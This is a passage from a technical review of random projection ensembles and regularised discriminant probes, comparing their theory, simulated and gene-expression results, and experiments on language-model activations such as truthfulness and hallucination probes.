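The separation of 2.4 is only a lower limit, though. Another direction might separate the classes better, and any difference in covariance would add to the divergence. For example, 30% more variance in every direction for one class would alone give a KL divergence of 0.016p to 0.019p. But such a difference would be easy to find without QDA. With equal noise in all directions, the squared distance of an activation from the mean varies by only about 2% within a class, so a threshold on that squared distance would separate the classes.

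A result at a single value of p can't refute A3, because the assumption allows any positive ν₀. Even a ratio of 0.0007 would satisfy it if the ratio stayed constant as p grew. The comparison does show that a probe can perform well at p = 4,096 when its measured separation is far below the level used in this theorem's simulations. Testing A3 would require the divergence for the same task at many values of p. Even those results would be hard to interpret, because models of different widths also differ in their training and abilities.

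Estimating the divergence from few examples is unreliable too. Deb and colleagues checked A3 on gene-expression data by estimating a lower bound,

½(μ̂₁ − μ̂₀)ᵀ(I + Σ̂₁)⁻¹(μ̂₁ − μ̂₀),

and dividing it by p. However, noise in the averages makes this quantity grow like p even when the classes are identical. With 25 examples per class and unit variance in every direction, two identical classes would score about 0.04. The bound also depends on the units of measurement, so a high value is weak evidence for A3.

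Ying and colleagues likewise report estimated separations between 22 and 2,725 for activations. Even the lowest would imply almost no errors. But they calculated these values on the same examples they used to estimate the means and covariances, and for their largest model they had fewer examples than dimensions, so overfitting is probably a large part of why the values are so high.

A3 is also stronger than good classification requires. With equal covariances and known parameters, QDA's error is Φ(−Δ/2), which vanishes however slowly Δ grows, although Deb and colleagues describe growth of order p as the minimum needed. For estimated parameters, Wang, Wu and Yao (2021) show in *High Dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* that, when classes differ by many small amounts and have sparse inverse covariances, QDA can succeed if the squared distance between the means, or the squared size of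 the difference between the inverse covariances, is much larger than √(p/n). At p = 4,096 and n = 100, √(p/n) is 6.4, whereas the squared separation in the last row of the table is 164.

Wang and colleagues also identify a region in which every classifier fails. One of their methods gets closer to that limit than ordinary QDA by adding the features with equal weight. This works because they assume the mean differences all have the same sign. When we train a probe, we don't know whether this holds for the coordinates of an activation.

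### A bound for a single projection

Palias and Kabán (2023) instead derived an upper bound on the error of QDA in a single random projection when the parameters are known. Their bound holds at finite p and needs neither A2 nor A3. It depends on the distance between the means and on each covariance's trace and largest eigenvalue, but not on p directly. The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is called the effective rank. It equals p when the noise is the same in all directions and is much smaller when a few directions dominate, so the bound suits data that fill only a small part of a high-dimensional space. In simulations with the effective rank held at 50, the error stayed roughly level as p rose to 1,000.

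The bound doesn't account for averaging over projections or for estimation error. Deb and colleagues point out that it also becomes uninformative when the classes have the same means, traces and largest eigenvalues, even if their correlations differ greatly.

The bound can be loose when the means differ. With equal noise in 4,096 directions and d = 10, the bound falls below 1 only when the separation is above about 60. At that separation, the actual error in a typical projection is about 7%. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which properties of the data matter than for predicting a probe's accuracy.

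### Running costs

Unlike the LDA ensemble, the quadratic one doesn't reduce to a single weight vector after training, because its average contains a p × p matrix. There are two ways to run it:

- **Keep the projections.** With B = 200 and d = 10, this takes Bdp ≈ 8.2 million multiplications per activation, plus a negligible amount for QDA in ten dimensions.
- **Combine them into one matrix.** A full p × p quadratic form takes p² ≈ 16.8 million multiplications, or about half that if the program uses the matrix's symmetry.

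Projection saves little or no computation over an efficient full quadratic form at this size. Very sparse matrices reduce the projection step to about 128,000 additions and subtractions, although Deb and colleagues found that the sparse and Gaussian versions took similar time in practice. A mean-difference probe needs 4,096 multiplications.

Regularised QDA can also avoid the full matrix. When n is below p, each estimated covariance has at most nₖ − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so with 100 labelled examples the two quadratic forms together take about 0.4 million multiplications, a twentieth of the number for the Gaussian ensemble. The two methods take the same number at around 2,000 examples. Both take far fewer than running the language model, which needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token if it has 8 billion parameters.

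Training the ensemble takes about Bnpd operations, or 0.8 billion with 100 examples, compared with 51 billion for the voting ensemble. But 200 projections may not be enough for a probe. With equal noise and known parameters, they give 75% accuracy at a separation of 2.4, while an infinite ensemble reaches 88%. At a separation of 12.8, they give 99.99%.

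## Simulations and gene-expression tests

In simulations, averaged QDA makes almost no errors on some pairs of classes that two simpler quadratic rules can't separate at all. It also did best on gene data from 54 leukaemia patients. Deb and colleagues didn't compare it with ridge LDA, regularised QDA or the mean difference. Cannings and Samworth tested their voting ensemble against regularised linear classifiers, and a linear support vector machine was more accurate than the ensemble on their only real dataset with thousands of dimensions.

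### Four simulated problems

Each of Deb and colleagues' simulations has two equally common Gaussian classes, with 100 training and 200 test examples per class. They used six values of p from 512 to 10,000 and repeated each simulation 50 times. Their ensemble averaged 200 projections to d = 10, with either Gaussian or sparse matrices. The four schemes differ in what separates the classes:

- **Scheme 1, means and variances.** One class has 30% more variance in nearly all coordinates. The means differ by 1 in some coordinates (146 of them at p = 4,096), and the blocks of correlated coordinates have different sizes.
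- **Scheme 2, correlations only.** The means are equal and every variance is 1. At p = 4,096, one class has 27 blocks of 147 coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 inside each block, and the other has 12 blocks of 337.
- **Scheme 3, overall scale.** The means are equal, and one covariance matrix is 1.3 times the other.
- **Scheme 4, location of the variance.** The means are equal, but one class has very large variances in the first √p coordinates and the other has them in the last √p. At p = 10,000, these variances are between 152 and 251, compared with 1 elsewhere.

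Three of the competing methods were fast enough to run at every p. Aoshima and Yata's distance rule uses only each class's mean and total variance. ppQDA summarises each covariance matrix by its average variance and average covariance. High-dimensional discriminant analysis (HDDA) assumes that each class varies mainly within a low-dimensional subspace. The voting ensemble used d = 10 and its default 25,000 projections. The table gives average error rates.

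| Scheme | p | Distance rule | ppQDA | HDDA | Voting ensemble | Averaged QDA, Gaussian | Averaged QDA, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 14% | 8% | 14% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 512 | 50% | 48% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 50% | 49% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 512 | 50% | 1% | 43% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 50% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
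| 4 | 512 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 49% | 49% | 23% | 13% | 2% | 0% |

Averaged QDA is clearly better than the two summary-based rules in Schemes 2 and 4, where the classes differ only in the structure of their covariance. This is expected, because the summaries those rules use are the same for both classes. In Schemes 1 and 3, where the average variance differs, ppQDA has the lower error at large p.

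HDDA was erratic, and its error in Scheme 2 was 0% at p = 512, 50% at p = 1,024 and 29% at p = 2,048. Two other methods, which assume that most of the relevant parameters are zero, did well in some schemes but were too slow for large p. One took about two hours at p = 1,024.

The voting ensemble's error is low in most cases but reaches 13% in Scheme 4 at p = 10,000. This may be because the two classes look much alike in any one Gaussian projection. Unlike averaging scores, voting discards information about how strongly each projection favours a class.

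Sparse matrices work better than Gaussian ones in Scheme 4 because only particular coordinates have large variances. At p = 10,000, each row of a sparse matrix uses about 100 coordinates, including on average one high-variance coordinate from each class's set. A row that uses two from one set and none from the other produces a projected value with about five times as much variance in one class as in the other. A Gaussian row combines all the coordinates, so the variances in the two classes are nearly equal.

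### How hard the simulated problems are

Deb and colleagues state that the lowest possible error is zero in all four schemes. The data contain so much information that a classifier can discard most of it and still do well. We therefore can't infer from an error of 2% how the method would perform on a probe whose best possible error is 10%.

Some of the problems have much simpler solutions. In Scheme 3, one could classify each example by thresholding its squared length. By a normal approximation, this rule has an error of about 4% at p = 512 and under 1% at p = 1,024, while averaged QDA had 8% and 5%. In Scheme 4, QDA with all correlations set to zero would make almost no errors, since 200 of the 10,000 coordinates differ in variance by a factor of more than 150.

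The description of Scheme 3 can't be quite right. If one covariance matrix is 1.3 times the other, no classifier can have an error below about 1.8% at p = 512, but one of the slow methods had an average error of 0%. The simulated classes probably differed by more than the text states.

Scheme 2 is the best evidence for averaged QDA, because no rule based on single coordinates can solve it. But its correlated blocks create a few directions of very large variance. At p = 4,096, one class has 27 directions with variance 132, and the other has 12 with variance 303. A strongly regularised QDA can also detect this kind of correlation.

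The missing baselines differ by scheme. In Schemes 2, 3 and 4 the class means are equal, so ridge LDA and the mean difference would be at chance, and regularised QDA would be the useful comparison. In theory, a large quadratic ensemble behaves much like QDA with a ridge penalty. Deb and colleagues discuss Friedman's 1989 regularised discriminant analysis and a version of discriminant analysis that ignores correlations, but include neither in the experiments. The simulations therefore can't show whether the random projections themselves contributed anything.

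In Scheme 1 the means differ, so an ordinary mean-difference probe would do fairly well. Extending the earlier accuracy formula to these covariance matrices gives the probe an error of about 15% at p = 512, 6% at p = 4,096 and 3% at p = 10,000. Averaged QDA with Gaussian matrices had errors of 6%, 3% and 2% at the same values of p. It does better because it also uses the difference in variance, but its advantage almost disappears at the largest p.

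### The voting ensemble against regularised linear classifiers

Cannings and Samworth compared their voting ensemble with a wider range of methods on four simulated models and eight real datasets, averaging each result over 100 repetitions. For the real data, they drew a small training set each time and tested on many of the remaining examples, so the standard errors are usually well under one percentage point.

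Two of the competing methods resemble the probes that researchers usually train. The linear support vector machine penalises the squared length of its weight vector, as ridge regression does. The penalised logistic regression uses an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero and suits classes that differ in only a few coordinates. The table shows cases with fewer training examples than dimensions.

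| Data | p | n | Best voting ensemble | Linear support vector machine | Logistic regression, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, rotated means | 100 | 50 | 8.1% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| Simulated, rotated means | 1,000 | 50 | 20.4% | 13.2% | 30.0% |
| Simulated, rotated means | 1,000 | 200 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 13.7% |
| Musk molecules | 166 | 100 | 11.8% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Heart arrhythmia | 194 | 50 | 30.5% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
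| Walking or lying down | 561 | 50 | 0.15% | 0.19% | – |
| Digits 4 and 9 (Gisette) | 5,000 | 50 | 15.5% | 11.9% | – |
| Digits 4 and 9 (Gisette) | 5,000 | 200 | 10.5% | 6.8% | – |

The ensemble has the lower error on the datasets with a few hundred dimensions or fewer. The support vector machine's error is 7 points lower with 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and about 4 points lower on the digits. Even with 1,000 training examples, the ensemble's error on the digits is 9.4%, compared with 4.5% for the support vector machine.

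These comparisons also favour the ensemble slightly, because the table uses the best of several versions, chosen after the results were known. Cannings and Samworth's summary, in which a projection ensemble had the lowest error in 23 of 36 settings, has the same bias. They ran up to six versions, with different base classifiers and values of d, and counted a win if any of them had the lowest error.

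The paper attributes the poor result on the digits to the many zeros in the data, which a Gaussian projection mixes with everything else. This explanation seems incomplete because, apart from any rescaling of the features, a linear support vector machine doesn't use the zeros either, since rotating the data would leave its predictions unchanged. Another possible explanation is that d = 5 is too small for 5,000 dimensions.

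Of the four simulated models, the one with rotated means is closest to a probing problem. Its class means differ along a direction spread over all the coordinates, and one direction unrelated to the label has very large variance. At p = 1,000, raising d from 5 to 10 reduced the error of the LDA version at every sample size, for example from 10.2% to 8.3% with 200 examples. The voting ensemble did very well with enough labels. With 1,000 examples, its error was 5.8%, compared with 8.6% for the support vector machine and a lowest possible error of 4.1%.

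The other models have curved boundaries or heavy tails. In one, the first class is Gaussian and the second has independent coordinates with twice the variance. With 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the QDA version had an error of 1.0%, while every linear method performed close to chance. Squared length alone would also separate these classes almost perfectly. With so few labels, a larger d increased the error, which reached 10.1% at d = 10.

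In another model, each class consists of two clusters, so linear methods fail completely. The best voting ensemble had an error of 23.6% with 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, compared with 10.0% for nearest neighbours without projection.

The comparison methods don't include ridge LDA, the mean difference or logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so the linear support vector machine (SVM) has to serve as a proxy for all three. The SVM also needs much less compute than the LDA ensemble. In timing runs with 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, it took 0.14 seconds on one machine, while the ensemble took 9.7 seconds on 50 machines.

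### Tests of averaged LDA

The experiments on averaged LDA mostly concern the choice of d. In 2020, Niyazi and colleagues used them to check their method of estimating the error from the training set, with B = 100 throughout.

One simulation has 200 training examples in 400 dimensions, with one direction that has about 100 times the variance of the others. The ensemble's error was lowest at d = 66, where it was 7.5%. The stated means and covariance imply a lowest possible error of about 3.4%, and an error of roughly 25% for a mean-difference probe. The ensemble does better than that probe because it puts less weight on the high-variance direction. Ridge LDA would do this too, but the experiments don't include it.

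They also tested the ensemble on three real datasets with fewer examples than dimensions, using repeated ten-fold cross-validation:

- For 128 recordings of two similar vowels, with p = 256, the error was 15.9% at d = 19.
- For 76 videos of intestinal lesions, with p = 689, it was 14.1% at d = 5. Calling every lesion malignant would give 27.6%.
- For gene-expression data from 102 men with or without prostate cancer, with p = 6,032, it was 32.2% at d = 14. Always predicting cancer would give 49%.

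These are the lowest values over all d, so they are slightly optimistic. Averaged LDA may still be able to do better on the prostate data than this result suggests. If the noise is similar in all directions, the number of projections should be well above p/d, which is about 430 at d = 14. At B = 100, much of the error could come from the random matrices.

Durrant and Kabán tested averaged LDA on several bioinformatics datasets and a very high-dimensional one from drug discovery. According to Niyazi and colleagues' summary, its performance was comparable to that of a support vector machine when the ensemble was large enough, and was sensitive to d. The rule of setting d to half the rank of the covariance estimate comes from the gene-expression experiments. Matching a support vector machine is respectable, but it doesn't show an advantage over ordinary regularisation, because a support vector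 machine is already a regularised classifier.

### Averaged QDA on gene-expression data

Deb and colleagues tested averaged QDA on four cancer datasets. They trained the classifier on all patients but one, classified the remaining patient, and repeated this for every patient. They used B = 200 and two values of d. The first was 2, and the second was the smaller of log p (rounded up) and the size of the smallest class, which is 10 for both leukaemia datasets.

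The table gives errors in percent. The numbers in brackets are labelled as standard deviations, but they match the standard error of a proportion for the given number of patients. The second column shows the error from always predicting the largest class.

| Dataset | Largest class | HDDA | Voting ensemble | Gaussian, d = 2 | Gaussian, larger d | Sparse, d = 2 | Sparse, larger d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
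| Leukaemia prognosis, 54 patients, 2 classes | 48.1 | 40.7 (6.7) | 38.9 (6.6) | 33.3 (6.4) | 14.8 (4.8) | 44.4 (6.8) | 11.1 (4.3) |
| Leukaemia type, 72 patients, 3 classes | 61.1 | 5.6 (2.7) | 5.6 (2.7) | 2.7 (1.9) | 5.6 (2.7) | 8.3 (3.3) | 5.6 (2.7) |
| Gastric cancer, 30 samples, 3 classes | 43.3 | 36.7 (8.8) | – | 33.3 (8.6) | 26.7 (8.1) | 33.3 (8.6) | 30.0 (8.4) |
| Brain tumours, 50 samples, 4 classes | 70.0 | 32.0 (6.6) | 38.0 (6.9) | 34.0 (6.7) | 38.0 (6.9) | 28.0 (6.3) | 32.0 (6.6) |

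Only the prognosis data, which record whether patients stayed in remission or relapsed, show a strong result. Raising d from 2 to 10 reduced the number of errors from 18 to 8 with Gaussian matrices, and from 24 to 6 with sparse ones. If the errors were independent, these drops would be about 2.3 and 4 standard errors. The small number of patients alone can't explain the second drop.

The reason a larger d helped so much is less clear. A larger d corresponds to a weaker ridge penalty, so the classifier may have benefited from using more of the covariance structure. But B stayed at 200, so the projections together covered at most 400 of the 12,625 dimensions at d = 2 and at most 2,000 at d = 10. Part of the improvement could therefore come from less randomness in the ensemble, and using more projections at d = 2 would help check this. A regularised QDA or even ridge LDA might also reach 11%.

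On the other three datasets, the differences amount to a few patients. For the brain tumours, raising d added two errors to both the sparse and Gaussian versions, and HDDA's error rate fell between theirs at d = 2. For the leukaemia types, the best and worst versions of averaged QDA made two and six errors out of 72. If two classifiers' errors were independent, it would take about 350 patients to separate error rates of 15% and 10% by two standard errors.

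The second value of d given by the rule is 7 for the brain tumours, but the smallest class has only seven samples, so its covariance estimate has rank six at most and cannot be inverted. The gastric data have the same problem at d = 5. In both cases, the classifier must have used a smaller d or some modified inverse.

Deb and colleagues conclude that projection ensembles generally outperform the three simpler methods, but two of those methods are weak baselines. On three of the four datasets, ppQDA did no better than always predicting the largest class, with error rates of 48%, 67% and 70%. The distance rule misclassified 60% of the gastric samples, which is worse than always predicting the largest class. A linear probe with an ordinary penalty would have been a more demanding comparison and would have taken seconds to run.

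### How far gene data resemble activations

Gene-expression datasets, like small sets of labeled activations, have far more features than samples, so discriminant classifiers face the same difficulties on both. Niyazi and colleagues describe typical gene datasets as having fewer than 100 samples, each with 5,000 to 10,000 features. A method that needs many hundreds of labels to work will therefore fail on such data.

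Unlike an activation coordinate, however, each coordinate in a gene dataset measures a particular gene, and a disease may change some genes a lot while leaving most unchanged. This helps methods that select coordinates and may help sparse random matrices, but features in activations may not be concentrated in a few coordinates. Results for Gaussian projections should carry over to activations more easily because rotating the data doesn't affect them, but they still depend on how unequal the variances are and which directions separate the classes.

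The prognosis data are also almost balanced, with 28 and 26 patients, while a probe for rare behaviour may have only a few positive examples. The closest match is the gastric cancer dataset, whose smallest class has five samples. Deb and colleagues could not run the voting ensemble on it because the ensemble's software doesn't support QDA with such small classes. They also report only error rates, not AUROC.

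Activations are easy to collect, which is their most useful difference from gene-expression data. A gene study can't easily add patients, so it has to draw both its training and test sets from the same few dozen. For a question such as whether a simple statement is true, researchers can label thousands of activations, train on 50 of them and test on the rest. Repeating this with many random training sets, as Cannings and Samworth did with their larger datasets, would let researchers measure differences of a percentage point or two.

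## Experiments on activations: covariance estimates and reduced dimensions

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that runs a random projection ensemble on language-model activations. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a single search can miss work. Existing experiments test the idea indirectly. Some compare probes that correct for the covariance to different degrees, and in theory a large ensemble of averaged LDA probes is another such correction. Others reduce the activations to fewer dimensions, occasionally at random, before training a probe. Most of these experiments used thousands of labels.

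### Mean difference, LDA and logistic regression compared

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of linear probes, using three models and three datasets. Each dataset supplies both factual and hallucinated answers, which the models only read. The datasets have 4,135 examples (TruthfulQA), 5,848 (FaithDial) and 20,000 (HaluEval), and five-fold cross-validation leaves about 3,300, 4,700 and 16,000 for training. The activations have 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in the other two models. The number of training examples, n, is therefore fairly close to the number of dimensions, p, for two of the three datasets, which in theory is where an unregularised covariance inverse does the most harm.

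The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after whitening | 0.790 |
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |

The paper labels its mean-difference results "Fisher", although they don't use a covariance matrix. Readers could mistake them for LDA results, because LDA is also known as Fisher's discriminant. The paper also gives two figures for the mean difference on TruthfulQA, an average of 0.818 in the main results and 0.893 in another table, without explaining the discrepancy.

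Penalised logistic regression beat the mean difference by 0.09 to 0.16 in every combination. LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage closed 73% of the average gap, so most of the mean difference's shortfall comes from not correcting for unequal and correlated noise. Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.032 comes from activations not being Gaussian, or from the L2 penalty acting as a kind of feature selection. Tuning may also contribute, because they used a penalty that had done best in a sweep, whereas Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is chosen to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, not to classify well. On the instruction-tuned versions of the models, changing C from the common default of 1 to 0.001 raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957, a difference two-thirds as large as the remaining gap.

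Whitening means multiplying the activations by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, so that every direction has the same variance. It made logistic regression worse than the plain mean difference. This fits the theory, because a strongly penalised logistic probe is close to the mean difference, and the mean difference in whitened coordinates is LDA with no ridge. Whitening scales up the weak directions before the penalty applies, which removes the penalty's protection.

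One of the paper's main arguments relies on a test that logistic regression must fail on any data. Lee and colleagues removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, retrained the probe and got an AUROC of 0.499, which they take as confirmation that this direction is necessary. But removing the direction makes the two class averages in the training set identical. The slope of the logistic loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between these averages, so it is also zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the probe gives every example the same score. The result therefore can't show how many directions carry the signal.

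They also argue that the classes differ in mean but not in covariance, because on TruthfulQA the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two class covariances have a correlation above 0.96. But two lists sorted from largest to smallest will usually correlate strongly, and eigenvalues don't show whether the directions differ. Their neural-network probe with 256 hidden units is better evidence. It could have used differences in covariance, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of that of penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations.

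The study includes an ensemble that averages the predictions of five penalised logistic probes, each trained on a different layer, without using random projections. Averaging raised the mean AUROC from 0.952 to 0.954. The main benefit is that users don't need to know the best layer in advance. Averaging helps most when the individual probes are noisy, and these probes had little noise because they were trained with thousands of labels and a good penalty.

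All these numbers depend on the paired set-up. In a small test on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated itself, the mean-difference direction from the paired data had an AUROC of 0.477. The directions also differ between datasets, and their average cosine is about 0.12. When Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral probes to a new dataset using 500 of its examples, the mean AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

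### The range from LDA to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied the strength of the correction directly by computing the ridge LDA direction for 13 values of the penalty λ, with the plain mean difference as the end point. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance gets the same weight as a multiple of the identity with the same total variance.

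The labelled data were 2,944 answers to TruthfulQA questions, marked true or false, and 1,000 Yelp reviews, marked positive or negative. Both sets are smaller than p. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the best probe had λ between τ and 3τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the train/test split, so the probes can't have done well by recognising questions.

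The gap between the mean difference and ridge LDA is largest for Gemma. The mean difference scored only 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, while ridge LDA reached 0.968 and 0.978 from the same class averages and labels. According to Sadeghi and Becker, most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to the concept. This matches the theoretical case of a few dominant directions unrelated to the label.

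Too little ridge also hurts. When n is below p and λ goes to zero, ridge LDA does not approach pseudo-inverse LDA, because its weights scale with 1/λ in directions where the sample has no within-class variance, and those directions come to hold nearly all the weight. Every training example in a class then gets exactly the same score, but this perfect fit is little evidence of accuracy on new examples.

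The best λ was also quite stable across depths. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurement at ten depths in each model, using a coarser grid of λ values. For truthfulness, λ = τ was the best value or statistically tied with it at every depth. For sentiment, the best values were mostly between τ and 10τ. This could be useful when labels are scarce, because τ can be calculated from the training data and no labels need to be set aside for tuning the penalty. However, the smallest training set had 1,000 labels, and the best λ might be different with 50.

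Lee and colleagues used a different method but chose a penalty of about the same strength. For balanced classes and small scores, L2-penalised logistic regression gives nearly the same direction as ridge LDA with a ridge constant of 4/(nC). At C = 0.001, that constant is 1.2 for TruthfulQA, 0.9 for FaithDial and 0.25 for HaluEval. Lee and colleagues had rescaled each coordinate to a variance of 1, so these values are roughly multiples of the average variance. The comparison is approximate, because the match between the two methods is crude for a probe that separates the classes well, and rescaling changes the effect of the ridge.

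These results also suggest how averaged LDA would behave on activations, since a large ensemble is close to ridge LDA with a penalty λ set by the projected dimension d and the sample eigenvalues. In an invented but plausible case, there are 1,000 labels and 4,096 dimensions, 100 directions share 90% of the sample variance equally, and the other 898 directions share the rest.

| Projected dimension (d) | Equivalent λ |
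|---|---|
| 5 | 790τ |
| 10 | 380τ |
| 380 | τ |
| 499 (half the rank) | 0.6τ |

With these eigenvalues, an ensemble at d = 10 would be close to the mean difference, which was the weak end of the range in all six combinations. With d at a few hundred, it should come close to the best AUROC. Durrant and Kabán recommend setting d to half the rank, which would be sensible here. An ensemble tuned this way might well make a good probe, but ridge LDA with λ = τ would too.

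Sadeghi and Becker were mainly interested in steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The mean difference can therefore be the right choice for steering even where it is a poor detector.

### LDA with 20,000 and 1.2 million examples

With enough labels, one can estimate the covariance almost exactly and see which effects are not due to estimation error. Bhandari and colleagues did this with three small models. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions and marked each answer correct or wrong. They then added the word "True" or "False" after the answer and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right. Each word followed correct and wrong answers equally often, so neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the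 label.

This produced 643,000 training examples for Gemma and 1.22 million for each of the other two models. For Llama and Qwen, Bhandari and colleagues also trained LDA on a random sample of 20,000 examples. The table shows the AUROC on new TriviaQA questions. The last column gives the results for a neural network with three hidden layers.

| Model | p | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, all examples | LDA, all examples, tuned shrinkage | Neural network |
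|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 2,304 | – | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

Using all the data raised LDA's AUROC by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen. The gain for Llama may be partly due to a change of layer, because the two versions use layers 14 and 16, each chosen on validation data.

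Bhandari and colleagues discuss the improvement in terms of the covariance estimate, and cite the Marchenko–Pastur spread of its eigenvalues. The accuracy formula from Cheng and colleagues points instead to noise in the class averages. Using the separation implied by the full-data results, about 0.4 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen, the formula predicts AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.58 at 20,000 examples, close to the measured values. Errors in the inverse covariance account for less than 0.01 of the predicted drop, and noise in the class averages accounts for nearly all the rest. When the separation is this small, that noise outweighs the true difference between the averages until n exceeds 4p/Δ², which is about 73,000 examples for Llama.

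Shrinkage made almost no difference when LDA was trained on all the data. The Ledoit–Wolf method set the shrinkage weight below 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tuning the weight on validation data changed the test results by at most 0.010. With hundreds of examples per dimension, the covariance estimate needs almost no correction. Bhandari and colleagues did not try shrinkage on the 20,000-example sample, so their result doesn't show whether it helps a probe with few labels.

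Full shrinkage, which removes all correlations and leaves the independence rule, reduced validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65. A method that keeps only the variances has far fewer numbers to estimate, but it would have lost much of the signal here.

The neural network beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 in all three models. The covariance was known too well for estimation error to explain this. The result also seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, whose neural network did no better than a linear probe. The difference may come from the labels, because telling whether "True" or "False" is the right word requires combining which word it is with whether the answer was correct. A linear probe succeeds only if the language model has already combined these two facts. A neural network can combine them itself, and Bhandari and colleagues say they can't rule out that it did.

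QDA might help with such labels too. Suppose the activations represent the correctness of the answer along one direction and the added word along another. The two features are then positively correlated in one class and negatively correlated in the other, but the class means are the same.

### Three ways of choosing directions

Projecting activations onto a smaller set of directions lets a probe work in fewer dimensions. A label-blind random projection draws these directions without using the data. A variance-guided projection keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, which requires activations but no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this, as does singular value decomposition (SVD), which is nearly the same method if the mean is subtracted first. A label-guided projection uses directions that separate the labelled examples, so it can overfit them.

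Random projection ensembles start from projections generated without the labels, though Cannings and Samworth then use the labels to discard most of them. Good results with PCA or with directions chosen using the labels are therefore not evidence that random projection works.

Lee and colleagues tried all three approaches on the same data, except that their random reduction selects individual coordinates ("neurons") instead of mixing them. In each case they trained logistic regression on the reduced activations. The averages are again over nine combinations, with thousands of training labels.

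| Choice of directions | d | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 100 | 0.840 |
| Largest variance (SVD) | 100 | 0.929 |
| Neurons selected with labels | 100 | 0.919 |
| Neurons selected with labels | 200 | 0.933 |
| Label-guided combinations | 2 | 0.910 |
| Label-guided combinations | 5 | 0.941 |
| All dimensions | 3,584 or 4,096 | 0.952 |

No reduction did better than keeping all the dimensions and applying a penalty. Two label-guided directions scored well above 100 random neurons. Perhaps more surprisingly, the 100 directions of largest variance, chosen without labels, slightly outperformed 100 neurons selected with labels. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons but to lie mostly within the directions of large variance. The selection of neurons was also unstable, as only four of the 20 top-ranked neurons were the same in all five rounds of cross-validation.

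### Label-blind reductions

The 100 random neurons do poorly by comparison, but much better than the equal-noise theory predicts. The Gaussian formula gives a separation of 1.41 for the random neurons and 2.35 for the full probe, so the random neurons keep about 36% of the squared separation. If the noise were equal and independent and the signal were spread evenly over the coordinates, 100 out of 4,096 would keep 2.4%, for an AUROC of about 0.60.

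The 36% is probably somewhat too high, because estimation error hurts the full probe more than the reduced one. Even so, neurons in these models must carry a lot of overlapping information, so the individual classifiers in a random projection ensemble could be considerably better on activations than in the equal-noise calculations, at least for d around 100. Lee and colleagues don't report results for smaller random subsets, and most of the tested voting ensembles use d of 10 or less.

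At d = 1, a random projection is nearly useless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions as a control for probes that detect whether a model is being evaluated. The test set has 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real user conversations. At every layer in six models, ten random directions averaged an AUROC close to 0.5, while the trained probes reached 0.7 or more.

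The average AUROC by itself carries very little information, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The expected average is therefore 0.5 even if every direction separates the classes well. The spread is more informative, and the AUROCs for individual directions stayed close to 0.5. The experiment also trained no classifier on the projected values, so it tests only the first step of an ensemble.

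Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, trained a classifier after random projection and lost very little accuracy. They fine-tuned each of three networks for a classification task, froze it, multiplied the final layer's output by one Gaussian random matrix, and trained a linear classifier on the result. For comparison, they used PCA and a projection matrix trained together with the classifier. The table shows their smallest value of d for each network.

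| Network and task | p | d | All dimensions | Random projection | PCA | Learned projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 kinds of image | 2,048 | 128 | 82.4% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| ViT-B/16, 100 kinds of image | 768 | 64 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| BERT-base, relation between two sentences | 768 | 64 | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 84.0% |

Accuracy falls by at most 2.2 points with these projections. If the noise were equal in every direction, they would keep only 6% to 8% of the squared separation, and accuracy would fall sharply. PCA is about as good or slightly better, but with a single random seed, differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

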